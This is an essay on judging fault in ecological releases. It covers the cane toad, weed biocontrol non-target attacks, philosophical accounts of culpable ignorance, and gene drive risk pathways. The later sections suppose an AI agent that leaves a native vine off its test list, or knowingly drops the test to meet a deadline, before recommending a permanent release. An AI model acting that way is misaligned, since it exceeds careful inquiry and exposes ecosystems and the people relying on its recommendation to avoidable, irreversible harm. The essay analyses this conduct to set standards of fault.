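Mungomery's 1934 article looks even more damaging. He wrote that a biological control project needed "the most mature consideration", because a false step could have disastrous consequences "through the upsetting of the whole biological balance". *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2014), a history of the toad in Australia, opens with the passage. It shows that he understood the general danger and the need for care, but it does not mention toads. He may have thought that he had given the matter mature consideration, since he had gone to Hawaii himself to see them.

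He could learn little from Hawaii about how the toads would affect Australian predators. The toads had been in Hawaii for only three years, and the islands have no native snakes. Predators in the toad's native range had evolved alongside it, but Australia has no native toads, so its predators had not.

### The tests nobody ran

PestSmart quotes *Entomology in the service of the State* (Griggs 2005), which found no evidence that the bureau's entomologists tested whether the toads "even ate the cane beetles". A test may have gone unrecorded, but the toads went into their pen on 24 June and the first release came eight weeks later, in the Queensland winter. Dodd had made his observations in midsummer, so a proper trial would have had to wait several months for the adult beetles to emerge.

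The design of the trial would have mattered too. A hungry toad will eat almost any insect put in front of it, so dropping a few beetles into the pen could have made toads look more effective than they would be in the field. The trial needed to measure how often greybacks came within a toad's reach. A netted enclosure around a feeding tree and some cane, with toads inside and the beetles free to behave normally, would have helped.

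The bureau could have tested the poison by offering toads to a few captive snakes and lizards and watching for a day or two. It already had a pen, which Buzacott had designed so that nothing could escape. Staff eventually ran a similar trial on poultry. According to Miller, the agriculture department defended the toad in 1947 by pointing out that hens had shared a pen with toads for long periods without harm. That defence came long after both cut-offs, but everything the method required was available in 1935. Griggs also contrasts the toad with the bureau's "cautious testing" of earlier ways to control the grubs.

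### What later research found

The full harm took decades to become obvious. According to The Conversation, the first survey of the toad's effects on Australian animals appeared 40 years after the release. The biologist Rick Shine and his colleagues have since studied those effects in detail, and the results are mixed. Among the studies that Shine and Phillips list, Letnic and colleagues (2008) reported mass deaths of freshwater crocodiles, while Somaweera and Shine (2012) described a "(non) impact" on the same species at Lake Argyle. Doody and colleagues (2009) found declines in whole predator populations. *Teacher Toads*, on the toad researchers' website Cane Toads in Oz, explains that large toads kill goannas (big native lizards) at their first encounter. The researchers therefore release a few small toads ahead of the invasion, so that young goannas can get sick and learn to avoid them.

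Several predictions of harm failed. Brown, Phillips and Shine found in 2011 that field data on tropical snakes did not support the predictions of laboratory studies. Froggatt had forecast that toads would eat the eggs and nestlings of "all our ground-nesting birds", but Beckmann and Shine (2012), in *How many of Australia’s ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk*, concluded that the available data suggest minimal impact on those birds. Shine and Phillips judge that scientists have done an "abysmal job" of predicting the toad's future, even with far better tools than the bureau had.

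This evidence helps show whether a skipped test would have revealed anything, though it cannot show what Mungomery should have known. A snake trial in 1935 would probably have produced some dead snakes. That would have been enough to warn the bureau about the danger to predators in general, but not to show which populations would collapse.

### Separate findings

| | August 1935 | From September 1936 |
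|---|---|---|
| Failure to control the beetles | Negligence | Recklessness, unless the bureau honestly thought it had settled the question |
| Poisoning of native predators | Negligence, narrowly | Negligence, clearly |

Nobody is normally at fault when a pest control method doesn't work. The bureau had tried insecticides, fungi and fumigation and could stop using them when the results were disappointing, but it could not take back the toads once it had released them. Only the expected benefit could justify whatever risk the toads carried, so the bureau needed good reason to expect it. In August 1935 it had a paper about different beetles in a different country, and a known reason to doubt that the result would carry over. Waiting one summer to check would have exposed the growers to another season of damage. That harm was real but small compared with a permanent release, so releasing the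 toads without checking was negligent.

By September 1936 the case against the bureau was stronger. *Australia's Amphibian Apocalypse* reports that the ban had let toads remain only where the bureau had already released them, around Cairns, Gordonvale, Innisfail and Tully. The bureau could have compared grub damage in areas with and without toads for another season or two before spreading them further. Instead, Mungomery gave the government dissections showing what the released toads had eaten, which left the same gap as Dexter's evidence. The bureau had a published doubt, an expert's objection and a federal ban to consider, but it still pressed for wider releases. If its files showed that its scientists sincerely believed the first season had settled the matter, the finding would drop to negligence.

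Whether the bureau could have foreseen the poisoning is harder to judge. In its favour, The Conversation reports that nobody understood the toxicity that became the main problem for native animals, and that releasing imported species untested was common practice. Even the objections usually quoted from Froggatt concern what the toad would eat and how fast it would breed, rather than its poison. Miller reports that the bureau's director praised the toad as a snake killer in 1947, so officials might not have objected to snake deaths even if they had foreseen them.

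Mungomery expected snakes and birds to eat the toads, and he knew the toads were poisonous because he had taken care to avoid the poison himself. He could have considered in an afternoon whether the toads would poison their predators. An industry's customs can fall short of reasonable care, and this missing check was quick and specific. On balance, the first release was negligent towards native predators, though a judge who gave more weight to the customs of the 1930s could reasonably call it an honest mistake.

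After Froggatt's warning, that defence is much weaker. He had called the toad "immune from enemies", while Mungomery thought that enemies were sure to eat it. Someone should have tested this disagreement by offering a toad to a snake. If Froggatt was right, the obvious next question was what made the toad immune, and the answer was its poison. A finding of recklessness would still require evidence that someone in the bureau made that connection and went ahead anyway, and the known record doesn't contain any.

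The decision to release more toads after September 1936 was more blameworthy than the original one, but it probably did less of the damage. Thousands of toads were already living around Gordonvale and Innisfail by the time of the ban, and they would very likely have spread without help. The later releases gave them a head start in the other sugar districts.

### What consensus excuses

Mungomery acted openly and with wide support. Turvey (2013), in *Cane Toads*, writes that cane growers, politicians and the nation's leading scientists supported the release, and describes the sugar scientists as so committed to solving the problem that they were "blinkered to adverse impacts". Government documents described in The Conversation show that a published paper supported using the toad, and that the proposal had passed international scientific review and met the quarantine rules. The Council for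 Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), then Australia's leading science body, endorsed it. The toad was also seen as a possible replacement for poisons such as arsenic.

The prickly pear programme had made biological control look very promising. In *The Conquest of Prickly Pear*, Dodd (1941) recalls how the imported moth transformed "a useless wilderness" within a few years. Mungomery knew the programme first-hand, having worked in the prickly pear laboratory from 1923, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science. But the moth attacked an imported cactus, while the toad, which eats many kinds of prey, was brought in against native beetles. Even George Wolcott, an entomologist who declared the toad a success in Puerto Rico, called it "one of the few instances on record" of a foreign predator fully controlling a native insect pest, and that rarity was a reason to expect failure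 elsewhere.

Agreement this wide does excuse some things. It makes bad faith very unlikely and makes it easier to believe that the scientists sincerely thought the toad was safe, which counts against recklessness. It also entitles people to rely on what others have actually checked. The bureau could take Dexter's word that toads in Puerto Rico ate the beetles there. The excuse is stronger for Joseph Lyons, the prime minister who lifted the ban, than for Mungomery, because a prime minister isn't expected to do the biological research himself. But Lyons's excuse is still limited, because he overruled his own health department.

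Agreement among the toad's supporters doesn't excuse their failure to ask a question that none of them had asked. Much of their support rested on the same evidence. Dexter's paper impressed Pemberton, Pemberton's toads in Hawaii became Queensland's example, and the bureau's application told federal officials that the toads would eat only night-flying insects. Each endorsement made the case look stronger, but none added a test on greyback beetles or native predators.

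The scientists also protected the consensus by dismissing Froggatt, the one person who challenged it in public, without a proper investigation. The Conversation quotes eminent colleagues who accused him of "an incurable bias" and of "biologically impossible apprehensions". He was wrong about the birds, so an investigation might have proved his critics right on that point.

An AI agent that reads several hundred papers could make the same mistake much faster. If forty of them recommend the fly, the agent should check how many separate host-range tests support the recommendations. If all forty rely on one trial that left out the native vine, the agent has no evidence that the vine is safe.

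## Telling an untested harm from an unpredictable one: the record of weed control

Most of the unexpected attacks by natural enemies released against weeds were on plants that nobody had tested. This matters for the fly because "nobody predicted it" could mean either that the larvae refused the native vine in tests and the flies attacked it anyway after release, or that nobody tested the vine. Biologists have been making such releases for more than 150 years, and the record is good enough to show roughly how often each has happened.

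### How host-range tests work

Researchers can't include every plant species in a country in a host-range test, so they start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards, because related plants tend to share the traits that an insect looks for in a host.

In a no-choice test, the insect gets one plant species and either lives on it or doesn't. This measures what *Successes We May Not Have Had* calls the fundamental host range, the plants the insect can live on, which its genes determine. In a choice test, the insect gets the weed and other plants together. This measures the realized host range, the plants it uses in a particular place, which also depends on what else grows there.

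*Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* (Stutz, De Clerck-Floate and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of test on a European moth whose larvae eat the roots of oxeye daisy, a weed in North America and Australia. For the no-choice tests, the researchers put five newly hatched larvae on each potted plant and cut most of the plants open four to six months later. Larvae had grown at least some on 11 of 74 non-target species. In outdoor cages, where females could choose where to lay their eggs, larvae were found on five of these species. In an open meadow, they were found on two, both garden daisies. Feeding had no measurable effect on the more popular of the two, the Shasta daisy, and the researchers recommended releasing the moth. The programme took about ten years.

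The drop from 11 species to two is normal. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, insects have a wider host range in the laboratory than in the field in the vast majority of cases. Anyone who relied on no-choice tests alone would reject many safe insects. Choice tests can make an unsafe insect look safe, because it may spare a plant only while its preferred host is nearby. If the release works and the weed becomes scarce, the surviving insects will be in much the same position as insects in a no-choice test.

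Some plants are missing from the tests for practical reasons. Stutz and colleagues could not obtain three of the native species on their list. Park, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* that endangered plants are especially difficult to test, because researchers need permits to collect them and often can't grow them to the right stage. Researchers commonly test a similar relative instead. Park and colleagues used the rare plants themselves, and worked with female weevils that were candidates for use against the weed houndstongue. They put the weevils into a forked tube and offered them the scent and sight of five rare native plants. The weevils nearly always chose houndstongue when it was on offer, and otherwise preferred an empty arm of the tube to the rare plants.

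An AI agent that can't arrange a normal test on the native vine could still suggest a stand-in species or a scent test, or at least state plainly that the vine is untested. *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores* warns that relying on relatedness can miss distantly related plants that share the relevant chemistry.

### What happened after 457 introductions

Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, tried to count every known attack on a non-target plant by an organism deliberately released against a weed up to 2008. They began with a world catalogue of releases and added earlier reviews, theses, unpublished reports and information from individual researchers. They included attacks on native plants and on useful ones such as crops, but only attacks in the field.

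The researchers drew on catalogue records of 457 species, nearly all insects, in 1,517 separate releases. Sixty of the species (13.1%) had attacked plants other than their targets. Some had attacked several plants in different ways, so the researchers split the record into 132 distinct cases and checked whether the evidence available before each release had pointed to the attack.

| Group | Cases | What an investigator would ask |
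|---|---|---|
| Predicted, or predictable from the evidence at the time | 70 | Why did the release go ahead? |
| Not predicted, and nobody had tested the plant | 58 | Should the plant have been on the list? |
| Not predicted, although researchers had tested the plant | 4 | Was the test sound? |

The 58 cases are easy to misread because Hinz and colleagues counted any attack on an untested plant as "not predicted/predictable". That rule is reasonable for a study of how well tests work, since a test that never took place can't be right or wrong. But it would be a bad rule for judging fault, because anyone could make a harm "unpredictable" by not looking for it. The researchers themselves assume that most of these attacks would have been predictable with a test, and conclude that a better choice of test plants could have avoided more than 90% of the unpredicted ones. An AI agent that took only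 the headline figure from the paper might wrongly report that about half of all attacks are unpredictable.

Some of the 58 gaps were excusable. In 19 of the 132 cases, huge numbers of insects ran out of the weed and briefly fed on unrelated plants nearby, on which they could not breed. Most of those plants were untested, and nobody had much reason to test them. Even if all 19 cases are among the 58, that leaves 39 without this excuse.

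Most of the 62 unpredicted cases are also old, with 51 coming from releases before 1990. Until about 1960, researchers tested the insects only on crops, if they tested them at all. For the next 30 years they also tested relatives of the weed, but typically ones from its homeland. From about 1990, they increasingly tested plants native to the country receiving the insect. A researcher in 1955 who had not tested native plants could cite standard practice, which is perhaps a weak excuse but one that an AI agent working now would not have.

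The four cases in which a tested plant was attacked come closest to honest mistakes, though not all of them qualify:

- **A leaf beetle in India** fed on sunflowers, which it had not even nibbled in tests. Pollen from the target weed had blown onto the sunflower leaves and stimulated the beetles to feed.
- **A seed beetle in New Zealand** attacked tree lucerne, a fodder plant. Researchers had tested that plant only with the weed present, and only twice.
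- **A gorse moth in New Zealand** attacked several other imported plants. Researchers had tested moths from Britain, but the released stock included the offspring of moths from Portugal, which did better on those plants.
- **A gall wasp in South Africa** briefly attacked a commercial tree when its numbers were exceptionally high. It too had undergone only choice tests.

None of the four did significant harm. The sunflower case looks like an honest mistake, since it is hard to think of a reasonable test that would have included drifting pollen. Releasing an untested population of the gorse moth looks careless, because it defeats the purpose of testing.

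The count of four slightly understates how often the tests fell short, however. In 21 of the 70 predictable cases, the earlier evidence had indicated some attack but not how extensive it would be. Adding those to the four gives 25 cases out of 132 in which people had relevant evidence but misjudged the kind or extent of the outcome.

### The base rates an AI agent should have known

A base rate is how often something happens across similar cases, before anyone looks at the details of the present one. The review was published in 2019 and is free to read, so an agent proposing the fly could easily have started from these figures.

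| Outcome | Share of the 457 species |
|---|---|
| Attacked any non-target plant | 60 (13.1%) |
| Attacked a native plant | 42 (9.2%) |
| Sustained a population on a non-target plant without needing the weed | 18 (3.9%) |
| Judged able to harm whole populations of a non-target plant | 2 (0.4%) |
| Spread to another country, unaided or by accident | 67 (14.7%) |

The first figure is probably too low because few people look for these attacks systematically. Researchers have looked hardest in New Zealand. Eight of the 50 species released there (16%) are known to attack non-target plants, but researchers have properly surveyed only 33, and eight of 33 is 24%. If the worldwide record were equally incomplete, 13.1% would become about 20%. This correction is crude because researchers may have started with the species they most suspected, and they have looked less hard in other countries. Landcare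 Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* also suggests that minor attacks go unreported. Hinz and colleagues think people would have noticed major ones, at least in the countries that use weed control most.

Attacks on non-target plants have become less common. Of the species first released before about 1960, 18.2% attacked a non-target plant, compared with 9.9% of those first released from 1991 to 2008. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop is much clearer when counted per release, where the rate fell from 14.8% to 5.3%. The share of species that sustained themselves on a non-target plant fell from 12% to 1%. Hinz and colleagues credit better tests, stricter import rules or both.

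Part of the fall may not be real, because recent releases have had less time to cause harm. One weevil took more than 20 years to reach the native thistles it later damaged, and an insect released in 2005 had been out for only 14 years when the review appeared. The share of attacks that fell on untested plants is better evidence of real progress, since it dropped from 54% for releases in 1961–1990 to 16% for those in 1991–2008.

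All these figures cover only direct attack. An insect that eats nothing but the weed can still cause harm, for example by feeding a predator that then eats more native insects too. Hinz and colleagues left such indirect effects out of their review because so few examples are documented. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* describes the methods for assessing them as in their "earliest infancy". The review therefore can't be used to argue that harms like the smothering of mussels by dead vines are unlikely.

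Biologists also disagree about what the record means for policy. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review, led by its scientist Kayri Havens, of more than 425 papers. Fewer than 3% were designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and also found that the insect had a measurable effect. Havens and her colleagues called for biocontrol to be used less often and monitored better. In *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)*, Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019) replied that every example of harm in the review came from first-generation programmes, and that these don't represent current practice. This is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't address the review's criticism of the evidence of benefit.

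The 0.4% figure understates the danger to the native vine because it is an average over hundreds of introductions, including many to places where the weed had few close native relatives. The vine is related to the weed, and 76% of attacks fell on plants in the weed's own family. The recent rates are also low partly because researchers now test native relatives and reject insects that eat them, so an agent that skipped this test can't rely on those rates.

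### The thistle weevil

One of the two species that make up the 0.4% is *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a Eurasian weevil whose larvae eat the developing flower heads of thistles. Biologists released it in Canada in 1968 and in the United States a year later, mainly to control musk thistle, an invasive plant in the genus *Carduus*. According to *Invasive Plants of the Eastern United States*, North America has no native *Carduus* species but about 100 native species of the related genus *Cirsium*.

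Researchers did test the weevil before its release. *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs their work. Field records from Europe showed the weevil using seven of nine *Carduus* species and four of 17 *Cirsium* species. In no-choice feeding tests, adults accepted 12 of 16 European thistles. The researchers offered them leaves from only one North American species, wavyleaf thistle, which the weevils ate inconsistently. The most important test was whether larvae could develop inside the flower heads. It used two *Carduus* and two *Cirsium* species, all European, and the weevil completed its development on all four.

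The researchers knew that *Cirsium* thistles could support the weevil, and anyone could have looked up how many grew in North America. They expected no major harm for three reasons: the weevil preferred musk thistle, its larvae survived better there, and native thistles were too sparse to support many weevils. These arguments were sensible, but nobody tested them on a native plant before the release. There was little concern for native thistles anyway, and some ranchers saw damage to them as a bonus.

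The weevil was developing on native thistles soon after its release, and by 2001 biologists had found it on 22 native species. The best record of the effects comes from two prairie reserves in the Sandhills of Nebraska, where ecologists were already studying Platte thistle, a native with a small range. Louda (1998), in *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus*, reports that ecologists found no weevils there in 16 years of observation. The weevils appeared in 1993, more than 20 years after their first release in the state, and multiplied quickly. By 1996 they had cut the thistle's seed production by 86%, on top of the losses to native insects, and the number of plants in the study plots then fell sharply.

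One possible excuse was that the weevil had evolved a new preference since the tests. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, expected to find that it had. They collected weevils whose ancestors had lived in North America for 28 generations and gave them a cut branch each of musk thistle and Platte thistle. The weevils still preferred musk thistle, laying eggs on it in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%, and their larvae grew better on it. But musk thistle doesn't grow in that part of the Sandhills, so the preference that had reassured people was irrelevant there. Platte thistle also flowers just when the weevils are laying eggs.

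The spread to native thistles was therefore predictable, though nobody predicted it. Nobody could have predicted the scale of the damage from the tests alone. They showed that the weevil could live on *Cirsium*, but not how many seeds a sparse native species would lose or whether it could withstand the loss. Finding that out would have taken further studies, which nobody did. The limits of the tests are a weak defence for people who had enough evidence to know that they needed more.

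The later releases of the weevil, like the second wave of cane toads, are harder to excuse than the first. By 1984, Helmut Zwölfer and Peter Harris, two of the scientists most closely involved, had acknowledged in print that it was "difficult to present a convincing argument" that native thistles would escape damage, though they added that the effects in Canada had so far been negligible. People went on moving the weevil freely around the United States until August 2000, when the Department of Agriculture removed it from its list of pre-approved insects. iBiocontrol's *musk thistle head weevil Rhinocyllus conicus* currently lists it as not approved in the United States but approved in Canada.

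The other species, *Larinus planus*, shows that adding native plants to the test list isn't always enough. This European weevil reached North America by accident. Before it was deliberately released in Canada, a researcher tested it on five native thistles. It laid eggs on two of them and the larvae began to develop, but no adults emerged. The researcher concluded in 1990 that the weevil was unlikely to form significant populations on native thistles, and agencies spread it across several western states and British Columbia. Ecologists in Colorado later found that it had destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing heads of one uncommon native thistle but had done little damage to the weed nearby. If there was a fault here, it was reading a worrying test result too optimistically.

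### The cactus moth and the next country

The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* had already cleared prickly pear from Australia, which has no native prickly pears. In 1957, biologists released the moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, where prickly pears were native but ranchers regarded them as weeds. It controlled them there too, and spread through the islands. In 1989 it turned up in Florida, having either flown there or arrived on imported nursery plants. Louda and colleagues report that it now develops on five of Florida's six native prickly pears, and that in later tests it could complete its development on all six. It also hinders efforts to restore one of the rarest. From Florida, it threatens the many native species of the American Southwest and Mexico.

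People could have foreseen this harm without a new experiment. The moth eats almost every prickly pear in its home range, and one of the species it was controlling in Australia is native to Florida. By the 1960s, American officials had considered releasing it on the mainland and decided against it, partly to protect Mexico's prickly pear crop. That decision came after the 1957 release on Nevis, so it doesn't prove what the people there knew, but they had access to all the information behind it. Hinz and colleagues call the release a legal act by sovereign countries but still conclude that the moth's likely spread to the United States "should have been anticipated".

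The harm may be less than people feared. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, surveys of Nevis and nearby St Kitts 50 years later found no extinctions. That finding helps us judge how much damage occurred, but it has no bearing on whether someone should have checked a map beforehand.

Species released for weed control cross borders often enough that an AI agent should assume it could happen. Of the 67 species that reached other countries unaided or by accident, 14 attacked non-target plants there, and six of those had caused no recorded trouble where people first released them. Yet *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* finds that risk assessors don't routinely consider spread beyond the intended range. The department's permit for the fly covers one state, but the AI agent's list of test plants should include plants from every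 place the fly could reach and survive.

### When not knowing is itself a fault

The people who released the thistle weevil didn't know what it would do to Platte thistle. Whether that excuses them depends on why they didn't know. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. His medical journal had recently published a warning, but he hadn't read it. Smith calls the failure to learn what he should have learned the "benighting act", and the harmful act he then commits out of ignorance the "unwitting wrongful act". The doctor is trying to help when he gives the oxygen, so any blame has to begin with his failure to read the journal.

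A decision not to test works the same way. Leaving the native vine off the test list is the benighting act, and recommending the fly is the unwitting one. An investigator who reads only the recommendation may find nothing wrong, because it follows from the evidence the agent had. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it drew up the list. The investigator should judge that step by what the agent knew then: the vine was related to the weed and grew along the same rivers, a test would take a season or two, and the release would be permanent.

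Smith also asks whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for not reading. If all the blame is for the failure to find out, a department that releases an untested fly is equally at fault whether the fly destroys the native vine or happens to spare it. That fits a test that judges the decision rather than the outcome.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen accepts that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant, but he concludes that we are rarely entitled to be confident that anyone is to blame. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), he argues that we must also ask whether people are to blame for the act that left them ignorant. If a doctor didn't read a journal because he sincerely thought it could wait, he was ignorant of how much it mattered, and that ignorance excuses him too unless some earlier failure caused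 it. The search for blame keeps moving back, and it can end only at a moment when he knew what he ought to do, all things considered, and knowingly did something else. Rosen thinks such moments are very hard to identify, because someone who seems to be acting against his own judgement may have just changed his mind.

Rosen's argument covers ignorance of what matters as well as ignorance of fact, so it may well excuse the researchers who tested the weevil in the 1960s. They left native thistles out of the larval tests at a time when the rules did not require including them and few people valued the plants. Nothing in the published history shows that anyone thought the thistles ought to be tested and then chose not to test them. The case against the people who kept distributing the weevil after 1984 is stronger, because the doubt was in print by then, but they could still have sincerely believed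 that the damage would stay negligible.

Many philosophers find this too lenient. William FitzPatrick, replying to Rosen in 2008, argued that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity if they could reasonably have been expected to do better, even if they never knowingly did wrong. This view is much closer to how the law treats negligence. Even if Rosen is right about moral blame, omitting the test still fell short of the standard, and a department needs to know that before it approves another insect. Rosen's argument also matters less for software, since we can call an AI agent's inquiry negligent without implying that the agent deserves to suffer for it.

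Rosen is right to ask whether the agent recognised the need for a test and went ahead without one. Suppose the agent's working notes show that it considered the native vine a likely host, estimated that a test would delay the release by a year, and dropped the test to meet the department's deadline. The agent was reckless if the risk was substantial and the deadline didn't justify taking it. If the vine never appeared in the notes, although any botanical database would have shown that it was a close relative, the agent was negligent. If botanists had placed the vine in a different family until a genetic study appeared after the release, and nothing else had suggested that it was a likely host, leaving it out was an honest mistake.

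## Checking whether the possible harms were traced: gene drive risk assessment

Nobody has released a gene drive, so developers have no record like the more than 1,500 earlier releases that weed researchers can learn from. They have to work out on paper how a release might cause harm. They do this mainly through problem formulation, the first stage of an environmental risk assessment, in which assessors decide what to protect and trace how the release could harm it. Anyone who later has to judge fault can use the resulting file to see which harms the assessors considered before the release and why they dismissed some of them.

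### From a protection goal to a test

For the fly, the process would have five steps:

1. **Protection goals.** Assessors take these from law, policy and consultation. Here, the state wants to keep the native plants of its river forests.
2. **Measurable endpoints.** No test can show whether a goal that broad has failed, so the assessors choose something to count, such as native vines per kilometre of riverbank. They also set a limit of concern, the smallest change that would count as harm, perhaps a loss of 20%.
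3. **Pathways to harm.** A pathway to harm is a written chain of events, each of which must happen for the release to cause a named harm. In this case, the flies reach the native vine, females lay eggs on it, the larvae survive there, and the damage kills vines faster than seedlings replace them.
4. **Risk hypotheses.** For each event in the chain, the assessors write a statement that evidence could disprove, usually that the event won't happen. One example is "Larvae cannot complete their development on the native vine."
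5. **An analysis plan.** The assessors decide what evidence would test each hypothesis, such as a host-range test, a model or a search of the literature.

If any one event in a chain can't happen, neither can the harm at its end. If every larva dies on the native vine in sound tests, assessors don't have to work out how many vines the flies would reach. They can therefore start with whichever hypothesis is easiest to test or most likely to settle the question. But the result rules out only that pathway. If adult flies carried a fungus from the imported vine to the native one, the native vine could collapse even if no larvae fed on it.

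### Forty-six pathways for one mosquito

*Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) applies this process to a gene drive meant to sharply reduce populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a group of nine closely related species that includes Africa's main malaria mosquitoes. The drive disrupts the *doublesex* gene, which females need to develop normally. Females with one copy of the drive can usually still breed and bite, so they pass it on, but females with two copies are sterile and can't bite. As the drive becomes more common, more females inherit two copies and the population shrinks.

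The researchers imagined releasing 5,000 modified males a year for six years in 434 settlements, about 1% of the settlements in a million square kilometres of West Africa. They drew on workshops in Ghana, Kenya, Botswana, Gabon and the United States to set four protection goals: biodiversity, water quality, human health and animal health. They then identified eight kinds of harm and 46 pathways that could lead to them, and 14 experts reviewed the results.

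| Harm | Pathways |
|---|---|
| More disease transmission among people | 13 |
| More disease transmission among livestock | 13 |
| Fewer valued species or weaker ecosystem services, such as pollination | 8 |
| Toxic, allergic or immune reactions in people | 5 |
| Worse water quality | 2 |
| Diseases in people that this mosquito did not carry before | 2 |
| Diseases in livestock that this mosquito did not carry before | 2 |
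| Toxic effects on livestock | 1 |

Most of these dangers shrink if the drive works, because fewer mosquitoes are left to cause them, but eight pathways become more dangerous. Some of these eight have already happened without gene drives. In the late 1950s, insecticide spraying in East Africa nearly eliminated malaria transmission in some places and cut the numbers of one species of malaria mosquito, but related species multiplied, apparently because they had lost a competitor. In Senegal, malaria fell after a campaign of bed nets and better drugs, then rose again about 30 months after people received the nets. Researchers attributed the rise partly to people losing immunity while they were catching malaria less often.

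One of the eight, pathway 29, involves a predator that eats both the malaria mosquito and another disease-carrying insect. While malaria mosquitoes are plentiful, they support enough predators to keep the other insect scarce. If the drive removes the mosquitoes, the predators decline, the other insect multiplies, and people catch more of the disease it carries. Connolly and colleagues wrote five hypotheses to test this chain.

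| Hypothesis | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| No predator feeds mainly on the malaria mosquito | Published studies, field observations and DNA from predators' guts |
| No such predator also eats another insect that spreads human disease | More of the same, needed only if the first hypothesis fails |
| The malaria mosquito does not keep another disease carrier scarce through a shared predator | Ecological models |
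| The other insect spreads the same diseases less efficiently, or spreads less harmful ones | Models of the net effect, and records of local disease |
| Total disease will not rise after the malaria mosquito declines | Results of earlier spraying and bed-net programmes |

The first three hypotheses concern whether the chain can happen. The last two could hold even if it does, because less malaria could outweigh more of another disease. That might justify a release, but a village that gets the other disease would still suffer a harm the assessors foresaw. The evidence for the last hypothesis is also weaker than it looks, because insecticide may kill the other insect too. A spraying programme that caused no surge therefore doesn't show that a drive aimed only at the malaria mosquito would be equally safe.

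Field research on the first hypothesis is under way. According to Gavi's *Genetically modified mosquitoes and malaria in Africa*, the universities of Ghana and Oxford have been studying the mosquito's role in its ecosystem with Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium developing gene drives for Africa.

The seven researchers who wrote the 46 pathways are not neutral. One of them, Austin Burt, helped create this particular drive and has led Target Malaria, and the paper calls the consortium's African partners research colleagues. This doesn't make the pathways wrong, since the people developing a mosquito usually know the most about it, but it is a good reason for someone else to check for omissions.

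The gene drive assessors listed the pathways to harm that they had dropped, which makes it easier to check whether they traced the possible harms. They merged six pathways into others and removed 17 more. Five of the 17 led only to the gene drive losing its effect, which they did not count as a harm. Three concerned modified mosquitoes crossing borders. The assessors considered this a legal and socio-economic matter that fell outside a formal environmental risk assessment but deserved separate study. An investigator should check that such a study exists, because released organisms can cross borders, as the cactus moth did when it reached Florida.

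Connolly and colleagues also acknowledge several limits. Experts partly used their own judgement to decide which pathways were plausible. A straight chain can't represent feedback loops or parallel events. For most pathways, the researchers left defining exact endpoints and limits of concern to the next stage of the assessment, so nobody could yet say what result would count as failure. A department that approved a release based on such a list alone would be acting on an unfinished assessment.

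### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Connolly and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the steps. A later assessor or an AI agent might do so, and could easily underestimate the risk by a wide margin. The probabilities below are invented.

Suppose that pathway 29 has four steps in any given village:

- A local predator depends on the malaria mosquito.
- The predator declines when the mosquito does.
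- Another disease-carrying insect multiplies as a result.
- Total disease rises.

If four independent steps each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%. Across 434 settlements, the expected number suffering the harm is less than one.

But the steps may share a cause. Suppose one village in five has permanent water, where the predator and both insects live close together all year. There, each step has an 80% chance, and in the other villages it has a 5% chance. The average for each step is still 20%, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. The chance of the whole chain is now very different:

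0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.082

That is 8.2%, about 51 times the first answer, or roughly 36 of the 434 settlements. Nearly all the risk is in the villages with permanent water, where the chance is 41%.

Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if the assessor estimates how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. In this example, those probabilities are about 20%, 65%, 79% and 80%, and their product is 8.2%. An assessor who asks four specialists for separate estimates and multiplies them will get 0.16% instead. An investigator who finds such a calculation in an AI agent's file should check whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

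Errors can be correlated as well as events. In 14 of the 46 pathways, the researchers proposed testing whether modified mosquitoes transmit diseases better than ordinary ones. Using the same kind of experiment for many pathways is efficient, but a flaw in it could lead assessors to wrongly dismiss all 14.

Omitting a pathway causes a different error. Suppose the first answer of 0.16% is right, but the assessment omitted the possibility that the other insect might also multiply because it no longer competes with the malaria mosquito for food. If that pathway has an independent 2% chance of causing the same harm, the total chance is 1 − (0.9984 × 0.98), or about 2.16%, which is more than 13 times the recorded figure. More research on the listed pathway would hardly help, because even halving its probability would lower the total only to 2.08%.

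Small risks also add up. If each of the 46 pathways had an independent 0.16% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be about 7%. An assessor who dismissed each pathway as negligible would underestimate the total risk of the release.

A chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, however the steps are correlated. If good evidence shows at most a 1% chance that any predator depends on the malaria mosquito, pathway 29 has at most a 1% chance too. Testing one step well is therefore more useful than making rough guesses about all four.

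### No more harm than what?

Assessors also need to decide how much harm is acceptable. Connolly and colleagues quote a standard proposed in 2018 by James and colleagues, a scientific working group on gene drives. Under this standard, before a field test, developers should be able to justify the claim that the modified mosquitoes will do "no more harm to human health than wild-type mosquitoes" and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control.

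Assessors need to compare the release of a gene drive with something. Malaria killed an estimated 409,000 people worldwide in 2019, and a developer who had to prove that a drive was completely harmless might never release one that would save many lives. But the result of the assessment depends heavily on the comparator, which is what assessors compare the release with.

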